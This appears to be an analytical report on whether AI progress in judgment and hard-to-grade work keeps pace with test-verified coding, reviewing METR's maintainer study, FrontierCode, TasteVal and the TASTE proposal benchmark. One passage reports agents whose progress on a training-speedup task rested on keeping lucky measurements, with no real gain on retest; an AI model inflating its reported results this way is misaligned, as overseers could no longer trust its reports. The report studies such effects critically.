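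In Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness", Greg Burnham describes two kinds of world, either of which would produce correlated scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. He considers Claude's uneven profile weak evidence for the contingent world, and companies' heavy spending on specialized training data somewhat stronger evidence.

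In a deep world, progress in code would bring progress in judgment, perhaps at a lower but fairly stable rate. In a contingent world, judgment would improve about as fast as companies could find ways to train it. Its past rate would then be a poor guide, since a company might speed up progress considerably by spending heavily on judgment, or stop it by losing interest. Burnham suggests trying an unusual benchmark that companies couldn't have trained for and checking whether general capability predicts the scores. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what companies have trained on.

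### Four abilities instead of one

One way around the index's main limit is to let abilities grow apart. In late summer 2026, another group of researchers published a Bayesian version of the index with four abilities per model. Each benchmark has four weights, which determine how much each ability counts toward its score:

log-odds = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − difficulty

This is more realistic, because most tests draw on several skills. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark where scores depend mainly on a model's ability as a coding agent but also somewhat on its mathematical ability.

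The researchers named the four abilities after the analysis, based on the benchmarks that depended most on each one, rather than choosing them in advance. The four cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that models carry out as agents, and older question-answering tests.

Even when abilities are measured separately, a point of puzzle-solving can't be compared with a point of scientific reasoning, because we could double every model's puzzle-solving ability and halve the corresponding weights without changing the predictions. The researchers' version offers a possible solution because its test-takers also include nine groups of people, from average members of the public to committees of experts. These groups' levels can serve as milestones for timing the models' progress on each ability.

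On agentic tasks, the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in summer 2026, and on the current trend they would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they were also at about the generalist's level, and on trend would match a single expert by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. These dates don't suggest that one ability is improving much faster than the other, but they are very uncertain. Their 95% ranges extend several years later, and the human levels on agentic tasks are based on only a handful of measurements of people.

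Human groups are also an inconsistent scale for measuring models. The skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models had already passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but the researchers attribute this more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science.

The results also depend on assumptions the researchers added. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without added assumptions, repeated runs of the model produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and built in an expectation that each release in a family, such as Claude Opus, would improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

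The statistical model assumes steady improvement, which makes it harder to find domains where progress has slowed. Plentiful scores can override this assumption, but scores for hard-to-verify work are usually scarce, so the model's estimates may show progress that nobody has measured. This happened with the older question-answering tests. No one had run the most typical of them on recent AI models, so the estimates of those models' ability came from the assumption, and the researchers excluded these estimates from their forecasts.

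None of the four abilities corresponds to judgment. The agentic one combines SWE-Bench Pro, where programs test the code, with the Remote Labor Index, where people decide whether freelance work is good enough. That could mean that the two kinds of task draw on the same skill, or that there were too few human-judged benchmarks to form a separate ability. The two benchmarks also involve different tasks, so even a clear split between them wouldn't have shown that the grading method was the cause. To show that, researchers would need to grade the same work both ways.

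## The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) compares automatic test results with the judgments of people who maintain the software. Because the tasks and code are the same and only the grader differs, this is the closest study so far to a direct test of this report's question.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used, contains 500 problems that people reported in open-source software. A model receives the code and the report and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. Automated tests then check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything else they cover. Outside the benchmark, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the project.

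METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems. The patches came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. The problems were small, and people had fixed them by changing about 17 lines on average.

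METR counted a patch as a success with maintainers only if it also passed the tests. It assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed, and a side check supported this. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them.

Maintainers can disagree about what good code is, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR treats that rate as the highest achievable score and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

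### A clear gap in level and an uncertain one in rate

On average, the adjusted merge scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the test scores (standard error 2.7). They also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but that estimate has a standard error of 5.5, so its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. METR considers the gap in scores robust but the evidence for slower improvement weak.

The table gives both gaps in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. A negative rate gap means merge scores rose faster than test scores.

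| Version of the analysis | Level gap | Rate gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| No adjustment for the human baseline | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were state of the art on release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

In every version, the level gap is at least 18 points and about four or more standard errors from zero, while the rate gap is positive in some versions and negative in others.

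The gap in level is more certain than the gap in rate, partly because averages are easier to estimate than slopes. With 95 problems, the level gap for any one model has a standard error of about 6 points. Averaging five models reduces that to 2.7 points, which is small compared with the gap of 24 points. The error in the rate depends on how far apart the models' release dates are, and these five span only 15 months. As a result, the rate gap of about 10 points a year has a standard error of almost 6.

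Four of the models were also released within about seven months of each other, so the slope depends heavily on the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only 30 of its patches passed the tests, and a different verdict on any one of them would move the rate gap by more than a point a year.

The standard errors don't account for the choice of models, which also affects the results. The state-of-the-art version leaves out GPT-5, whose code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models. Including such a model late in the series makes progress as judged by maintainers look slower. The standard error of 12.1 seems high when only one model was dropped, since the sample sizes suggest 6 or 7, but a rate gap of 4.1 would be indistinguishable from zero with any of these standard errors.

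The rate gap varies between projects by more than chance would easily explain. It is 33.5 points a year larger for Sphinx than for scikit-learn, and the standard error of that difference is about 13. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the difference could come from the projects or from the reviewers. Either way, the overall figure depends on which 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects METR covered.

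### How much the human baseline matters

The adjusted and unadjusted results imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and the raw merge rate by about 12.5. Dividing by 0.68 raises the 12.5 to about 18, which narrows the gap between the two rates from 15.5 points a year to 9.6. The unadjusted gap is more than three standard errors from zero, so whether the rate result is statistically significant also depends on the adjustment.

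Some adjustment is clearly right, because if maintainers reject a third of good patches at random, a model's progress will look a third smaller than it is. But 47 patches give only a rough estimate of the baseline. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the rate gap could be 5 to 13 points a year and the level gap 16 to 30 points. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

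The 68% may also reflect something other than random rejection. Maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small changes. METR therefore tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way there. The results barely changed, and the gap in improvement rates was about 10 points a year after adjustment.

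The baseline is a valid correction only if maintainers make the same errors on AI patches as on human ones. They might have recognized some of the human patches, since the projects had already merged them, and that would make the baseline too high. Errors can also differ between models. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that language models judging SWE-bench Verified patches accepted more failed patches from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. Correcting the judges' scores with error rates from an older agent raised the error in comparisons with a newer one from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Maintainers may not make the same mistake, but if they do, merge rates overstate recent progress and the true rate gap is larger.

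### A constant share of a growing number

The same figures imply that on average about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests, and maintainers accepted about 23%, or two in five of those that passed.

If maintainers had accepted exactly two in five passing patches from every model, the raw merge rate would have risen by 11 points a year, two-fifths as fast as the test score, and the gap between them would have widened by 17 points a year. The actual merge rate rose slightly faster than 11 points a year. So the widening gap in percentage points doesn't mean that the quality of passing patches was falling, or even flat.

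Relative to each measure's own average, the merge rate grew slightly faster than the test score. In log-odds, the merge rate grew more slowly, by roughly 0.7 units a year (0.8 after the baseline adjustment) against 1.1 for the test score. Whether the merge rate improved more slowly therefore depends on the scale, even though both measures cover the same tasks and code.

### Reading the gap as a time lag

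METR also converted the results to time horizons, using the benchmark's rough estimates of how long each problem takes a person.

| Model | Released | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
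| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Again, the difference in level is large, but the difference in rate of improvement is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, so the horizon's doubling time could be anywhere from 13 years shorter by tests than by maintainers to two months longer. The problems in the benchmark don't vary much in length, so these estimates rely on extrapolation.

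The horizons allow a rough estimate of the time lag. Judged by the maintainers' standard, Sonnet 4.5 had an 8-minute horizon in September 2025. Judged by the tests, models passed 8 minutes between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7 to 15 months earlier. If horizons doubled at a steady pace between those two models, the lag is about a year.

The same calculation gives a lag of less than 8 months for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 13 months for GPT-5. The lag is longer for GPT-5 because its horizon under maintainers' judgments was shorter than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which is a decline rather than slower improvement. Horizons measured this way changed fourfold between two models released less than two months apart, so these lags can't establish a trend.

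### Did merge rates stop rising?

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further, concluding from METR's merge rates that language models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. It leaves out one model at a time, fits a curve to the other four and uses that curve to predict the missing merge rate. A rising line had an average squared error of 0.0129, a curve that steps up in late 2024 and then stays flat had an error of 0.0117, and a completely flat line had the lowest error, 0.0100.

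The typical errors were about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the flat line beat the others by less than 1.5 points. It also had an advantage because a rising line requires estimating a slope as well as a level, and five data points give a poor estimate of the slope. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, the rising line has to extend eight months back from four models released over seven months.

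With 95 problems per model, chance alone moves each raw merge rate by about 4 points. For these five release dates, a sloping line would then predict better than a flat one, on average, only if the true rate were rising by more than about 8 points a year. If real differences between models increase the scatter to 7 points, the threshold is about 13 points a year. METR's results imply growth of 12.5 points a year, so a flat line could easily predict better even if merge rates were rising exactly that fast.

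The apparently flat stretch runs only from February to September 2025, which is too short to support the claim about "over a year." Over those seven months, test scores rose at about 20 points a year, and the margin of error on growth in the raw merge rate is also about 20 points a year in either direction. Merge rates that look flat are therefore roughly compatible both with no growth and with growth as fast as on the tests.

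The merge rate also leaves out improvements that don't make a patch acceptable, though a programmer who has to finish the job would notice them. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely changed, but many attempts went from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

Entropic Thoughts accepts that ability may have jumped in late 2024, and perhaps again after Sonnet 4.5, but points out that nobody had measured newer models' merge rates as carefully. There is weak evidence of later progress. In February, METR (2026) said AI tools were probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It based this on conversations with developers, because so many refused to work without AI that its new experiment was no longer reliable.

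### Other differences between the two graders

Tests and maintainers differ in how strict they are as well as in how they judge code. METR counted a maintainer's opinion only if the patch had already passed the tests, so maintainers could only lower a model's score. Any second check, even an automated one, would have lowered it too.

A program could have caught some of the faults that maintainers found. Maintainers rejected some passing patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which means the tests were incomplete. They rejected others only for poor code quality. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example of poor code quality from a newer benchmark. The task was to send every warning in a program through one new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly.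 The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the lines of a single warning would end up in different places.

A stricter standard lowers scores, and it can also make them appear to rise more slowly, because scores near zero move less for the same amount of progress. At the average scores in METR's study, equal progress in log-odds would raise the test score by 28 points a year and the raw merge rate by only 20. That difference accounts for about half of the unadjusted gap in rates. To find out whether human judgment explains any of the rest, METR would need a program that grades code as strictly as the maintainers do. If the program's scores rose as slowly as the merge rate, the cause would be the higher standard.

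The models also had no chance to revise, although a maintainer who requests changes normally gets a new version. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that problems and patches in open-source projects often involve long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. METR compared the models' first submissions with a baseline of finished human patches, so it doesn't claim that models are incapable of passing review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems. If newer models also make better use of feedback, a test of first submissions will understate how fast models are improving.

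Maintainers' standards may change as AI writes more of the code they review. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind widely used software and found that the share of code changes with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Changing standards are unlikely to explain METR's rate gap. The same maintainers reviewed patches from old and new models in one study, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient from one round to the next. But changing standards would make it harder to compare METR's results with a later study's, or to measure progress from the patches that projects actually merge.

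Another weakness of real merges is that maintainers can be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. Speed is fairly easy to measure automatically, so in these cases an automatic check would have been stricter than the maintainers were.

### The missing repeat with newer models

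The newest model in the maintainer study is more than a year old. METR's *Notes*, which lists its research updates through mid-November 2026, includes no repeat of the study with later models.

FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition released in June 2026, is the nearest substitute. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and decided what would make a patch acceptable in their own projects. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

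Latent Space (2026), a newsletter with ties to the project, reports a huge acceleration on one tier of the tasks leading up to December 2025, just after the release of the last model METR tested. If the acceleration is real, Entropic Thoughts' flat line ended about when models' ability to write mergeable code was improving fastest.

But FrontierCode can't replace the maintainer study, because programs and language models judge the patches, using criteria that maintainers wrote in advance. Lu and colleagues also don't report how fast scores would have risen if the same patches had only needed to pass ordinary tests, so we can't compare the two rates of improvement. And Cognition has already moved its leaderboard to a new version of the benchmark, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes, so it is harder to follow one set of tasks over time.

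The benchmark may also make code quality easier to verify. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task turning their standards into checks that a computer can run, such as whether a patch touches unrelated files or whether the tests it adds fail on the old code. Companies can train models on checks like these. The more of a maintainer's judgment people can turn into such checks, the less code quality belongs among the hard-to-verify tasks.

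## One set of attempts, two growth rates

METR's maintainer study gave the same code to two kinds of grader, but the measured rate of improvement can change even when one program does all the grading, because researchers still have to choose how to turn its results into a measure of ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and calculated two measures from the same runs. One has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. The other has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of speeding up.

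### Planning experiments without writing the code

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal tests only design and interpretation, using eight problems they chose. The model under test describes an experiment in words, reads a report of what happened and decides what to try next. A second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model gains little from being a better programmer. AI monitors reject descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. They also reject reports that suggest what to do next.

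The eight tasks are secret, which makes it harder for companies to train on them, but the paper describes an example that was left out of the benchmark. The coding agent has to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. It then trains a small language model on the selection, and a program measures how well the small model predicts good-quality text in each language. A sensible researcher might test how much spam to remove, or how many times to repeat the few pages in Zulu.

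Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per model on nearly every task. Each run got 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI. They also paid 24 human experts, at least two per task, to direct the same coding agent within the same limits. The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, which favors the humans because it is compared with the average of a model's runs.

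### Two ways to score a run

The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and a model need to reach the same score. In the paper's example, the expert uses all 40 hours to reach a final score and the model reaches it after 20, so the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

The performance multiplier compares only the final results, regardless of speed. It sets a deliberately weak solution's score to 0 and the expert's final score to 1. The model in the example keeps improving after hour 20 and finishes with a performance multiplier of 1.5.

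If a model finishes below the expert, the compute multiplier is calculated in reverse, from how long the expert took to reach the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 has a compute multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts typically needed just under three hours, or about 7% of the 40 hours allowed, to match o1's final score.

METR (2026) describes both kinds of measure in a July review. Researchers usually compare scores at a fixed budget. Comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score has the advantage of still working after AI overtakes people at every budget. But the cost ratio is the same at every score only if the model's curve is the human curve sped up or slowed down by a constant factor. METR thinks agents' scores flatten out sooner than people's on most tasks today, so the ratio depends on which score the researcher picks.

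### Three months or fifteen

The table gives both multipliers for six of the models.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Among leading models, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8).

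Between GPT-4 and o3, the compute multiplier roughly tripled and the performance multiplier nearly doubled. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier nearly tripled again, but the performance multiplier rose by only 13%.

Diminishing returns could explain much of this. Suppose an expert reaches half of their final score in 4 hours, 90% in 20 and all of it in 40. A model that finishes at half the expert's final score then has a compute multiplier of 0.1, because the expert matched it in 4 of the 40 hours. A model that finishes at 90% has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that equals the expert has a multiplier of 1. Going from half to 90% multiplies the final score by 1.8 and the compute multiplier by 5. Going from 90% to 100% raises the final score by only a ninth but doubles the compute multiplier.

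If final scores grew by the same percentage every month, the compute multiplier in this example would still grow 2.4 times as fast in the second stretch as in the first. The only change would be that the models had reached the part of the expert's curve where a slightly better result takes many more hours.

When a model finishes below the expert, a direct comparison makes the compute multiplier on each task a rescaling of the final score. Loftus showed that such a rescaling can create or remove a difference in slopes, and here it can also create or remove an acceleration. The multiplier adds information when the model finishes above the expert's level, because it then depends on how quickly the model reached that level.

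Both measures are valid. A laboratory short of chips cares about reaching the same result in half the time, and by that measure progress has been very fast. Someone who wants the best possible result from 40 hours of computing gets 13% more from Opus 5.5 than from Opus 4.8.

The steady growth in final scores is also uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a change in that trend and found that the most likely date was the same day in December 2025, but the evidence was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Growth may have sped up by an amount that eight tasks can't reliably detect.

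A side experiment measured progress in research judgment another way. Jaffe and Sherburn showed models 1,173 of the experiments from these runs and asked them to predict the scores. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing the run's previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. Someone with only this result would probably not describe research taste as doubling every three months.

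### How solid is the break?

Jaffe and Sherburn tried every plausible date for a change in the compute multiplier's trend, fitted one line before it and another after it, and kept the date that fit best. Two lines explained 96% of the variation, compared with 82% for a single line. The exact date is less certain. When they repeated the search on resampled data, the best date was GPT-5.2's release 48% of the time and usually a nearby release otherwise. Only six of the leading models came out before GPT-5.2, so the interval for the earlier doubling time is very wide, at 6.6 to 54 months, but it doesn't overlap with the interval for the later one.

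A one-off jump can't explain the whole change. The compute multiplier more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out only weeks apart, and then rose another eightfold by Opus 5.5. The two fitted lines don't have to meet, so the jump doesn't make the second line steeper. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced them to meet, the later doubling time was 2.5 months.

The method for measuring old models could in principle have created the break. GPT-4 is so much weaker than the experts that we learn little about GPT-4 from a direct comparison, because every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore used three reference points: GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0. They compared each model with the reference closest to it in time. For this purpose, they gave the experts the release date of Opus 4.8.

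To put all the multipliers on one scale, they used models that could be measured against two references. If a model is twice as efficient as GPT-4 and a tenth as efficient as the experts, the experts are 20 times as efficient as GPT-4. A model that is 1.5 times as efficient as GPT-4 then has a multiplier of 1.5/20, or 0.075, in expert units.

These conversions are rough, because the ratio between two references varied by up to ninefold across tasks. But the switch from GPT-4 to the experts comes about a year before the break, so it probably did not cause the break. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared every model directly with the experts, changed which models could link the references, and dropped the two newest models. The median estimate of the later doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every version.

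The length of the runs mattered more. Ignoring everything after the first few hours lengthened the compute multiplier's recent doubling time and shortened the performance multiplier's, which fell from 14.6 months to 10.5 with a five-hour cutoff. We would expect the two rates to move closer together if diminishing returns cause the gap between them, because scores rise more steeply early in a run.

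The choice of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty. A model's multipliers often vary by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a different set of eight tasks could give a noticeably different trend.

### Judgment with fast feedback

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little random variation, and the model sees a score after every submission. TasteVal therefore measures judgment when feedback is fast. A model can make a poor choice, see the result and try something else, whereas the choice of a research program may take years to show results.

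It is also very different from judging research proposals, where Anthropic had to rely mainly on agreement with human researchers as a measure. The result is compatible with Greenblatt's view that taste improves slowly in most fields, since machine learning is a field where companies can train models on small research problems.

One of TasteVal's smaller experiments comes unusually close to testing whether weaker feedback affects a model's level of performance or its rate of improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which they told the model that a hidden score existed but not how the program calculated it, and never showed the model its own scores. They ran two models on both the original and messy versions.

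| Model | Normal version | Messy version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score cut the compute multiplier by about half for Opus 5.0 and by slightly more for Opus 4.5. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the multiplier rose eightfold in the normal version and more than ninefold in the messy one. Taken at face value, this means weaker feedback lowered the multiplier without slowing its growth. At the recent pace, losing half the multiplier amounts to a lag of about three months.

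But two models and four tasks are too few to establish this. Neither drop was statistically significant. If we treat the two drops as independent, their intervals are consistent with about one to five doublings in the messy version, compared with three in the normal one. The experts also never tried the messy versions, so the lower multipliers may understate how well models do there relative to people.

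In almost every messy run, the models built their own test data. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Some of the progress on tasks without a checker may therefore come from models getting better at making one. This skill would help much less on tasks whose quality nobody can measure.

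TasteVal also rewards skill at improving a solution more than originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Most of the better submissions combined published methods. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the trend may slow if further progress requires new ideas.

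They also estimated how the three-month doubling time would affect the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI might speed up its own development. Using TasteVal's rate raised the probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In this scenario, improvements in research taste are enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. The calculation assumes that the untested parts of taste, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast relative to general capability as the tested parts do. Jaffe and Sherburn say their results are upper bounds if the untested parts improve more slowly.

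### A pass mark that hid three years of progress

TasteVal's scores are continuous, so they showed improvement while models were still far below the experts. If Jaffe and Sherburn had counted only the runs that matched the expert, they would probably have seen few successes before 2026.

In the reproduction test from the opening section, models tried to recreate a 2018 experiment on AI safety through debate. Their results show that a pass mark can mislead. A correct program first trains a judge, a small neural network, to recognize handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It then runs a game in which two debaters take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both debaters search ahead for their best moves.

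GPT-3 got lost while writing the digit classifier. GPT-3.5 defined a classifier correctly but failed on other parts, for example by having the debaters play at random. GPT-4 got neither part right, and GPT-4 Turbo filled the hardest sections with placeholders. The first genuine search and debate appeared in one of o1's three attempts. The attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with the honest one. Most attempts from GPT-5 on succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

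Attempts had to meet all 14 requirements to pass, which could explain why almost none passed until GPT-5 even though they met more and more of the requirements from GPT-3.5 on. If a model has the same chance p of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 14 is p¹⁴.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
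| 50% | 7 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Improving from 7 requirements met to 11 closes more than half the gap to a perfect program, but with three attempts per model, an evaluator would most likely see no successes at either level. After that, a much smaller improvement raises the success rate from 4% to almost 50%.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used much the same arithmetic to argue that abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models because of the choice of score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) then found thresholds on some exams that persisted under continuous scores. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some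 of the jumps but not all.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends guarding against false jumps by switching to a continuous score where possible and looking at easy and hard tasks separately, because averaging them can also produce an apparent threshold.

Continuous scores can mislead too, by showing progress that isn't there. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and recorded each agent's best result so far. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both made progress by this measure, but when METR retested their final programs, neither was faster than the starting point. The agents had kept lucky measurements, and because a best-so-far score never falls, noise alone will push it up.

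A count of requirements met has a different weakness because it treats them all as equally important. A program with one missing minus sign could meet nearly all of them and still be useless as an experiment on debate. The count is better than the pass mark at showing that models were improving, but it doesn't measure how fast their research ability improved, because each additional requirement met may not reflect the same gain in ability.

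### Tasks that look unverifiable because models are bad at them

The researcher who ran the reproduction test argues that the task would have looked unsuitable for automatic rewards in 2023 only because a checker could barely have told that year's attempts apart. Once models began producing partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

This is consistent with the finding that the count was already rising from GPT-3.5 on, because that rise was from one model to the next, and reinforcement learning needs differences between several attempts by the same model. If all of one model's attempts meet the same two requirements, the training program has no better attempt to reward, even if an older model met none.

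The argument also uses "unverifiable" in a looser sense than usual. Anyone who understood the 2018 experiment could have written the list of requirements in 2023, so the task was verifiable all along, but a checker couldn't yet help a model learn. Many judgment tasks are harder to verify because nobody can write down in advance what a good answer must contain. One code-heavy test can't show how many other tasks only look unverifiable.

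Better models can make a task more useful for training and also harder to grade. A programmer could reject GPT-3's attempt at a glance, but to find a missing minus sign in a program that otherwise looks right, someone who knows how the game should work has to read it carefully.

If tasks seem more verifiable when models do them well, researchers who sort tasks by apparent verifiability can create the gap they are trying to measure. Tasks that models do very badly will tend to land in the hard-to-verify group, which lowers that group's level. If researchers move tasks to the verifiable group once models start to do them well, the hard-to-verify group keeps losing the tasks on which models improved most. Progress on the remaining tasks will then look slow, even if models were improving equally fast at everything. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the tasks once, before any model attempts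 them, and never moving them between groups.

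## Work graded by people: research proposals, professional tasks and creative writing

TasteVal's models received a score after every submission. Research proposals can't be scored this way because nobody has done the research yet, so experienced researchers usually judge them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark from such judgments in *TASTE*. For each pair of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the one researchers preferred. Researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and nearly all the others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

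This is fairly good evidence that models are worse than researchers at predicting what researchers prefer. It is very weak evidence about how fast models are improving, even though newer models score about the same as older ones.

### From opinions to an answer key

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship program at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

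The first round of scores was almost useless as an answer key, because two researchers who hadn't spoken to each other agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time. After the discussions, researchers who reported strong confidence agreed with researchers from the other pair 68% of the time. The benchmark uses only these confident, revised judgments, and only where the researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 50.

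The 77% figure is a rough estimate. For many pairs of proposals, no other researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a researcher in the other discussion pair and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The human figure of 77% also comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and it covers choices where someone felt sure of the answer. The models worked alone. A researcher who reads two proposals once and picks one would probably do worse.

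### Why a flat line here doesn't show a flat capability

The 19 models came out between October 2025 and the summer of 2026, when models were improving quickly at code. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best at long computer tasks, still scored near chance on TASTE. These scores alone do not establish that research judgment had not improved.

With only 92 pairs, though, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the models' errors are independent, the slope of a straight line through all 19 scores has a margin of error of roughly 10 points a year. The test could therefore easily miss improvement of 10 points a year, which would take models from guessing to the human level in less than three years.

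Most models also scored at the test's floor, the 50% expected from guessing. A model that learned to recognize the better proposal in one pair out of ten, and guessed on the rest, would score 55%, which is well within the margin of error for guessing on every pair.

Even Fable 5's lead could be luck, since the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. But two results suggest that Fable 5 was doing better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning came with the same increase in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is more than three standard errors above chance.

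If the settings were the same, these figures imply that Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs.

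So some models may have had useful judgment but applied it to the wrong thing. This makes the rate of improvement harder to measure, because the next model could score much higher just by following the instructions better. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were only 18 pairs.

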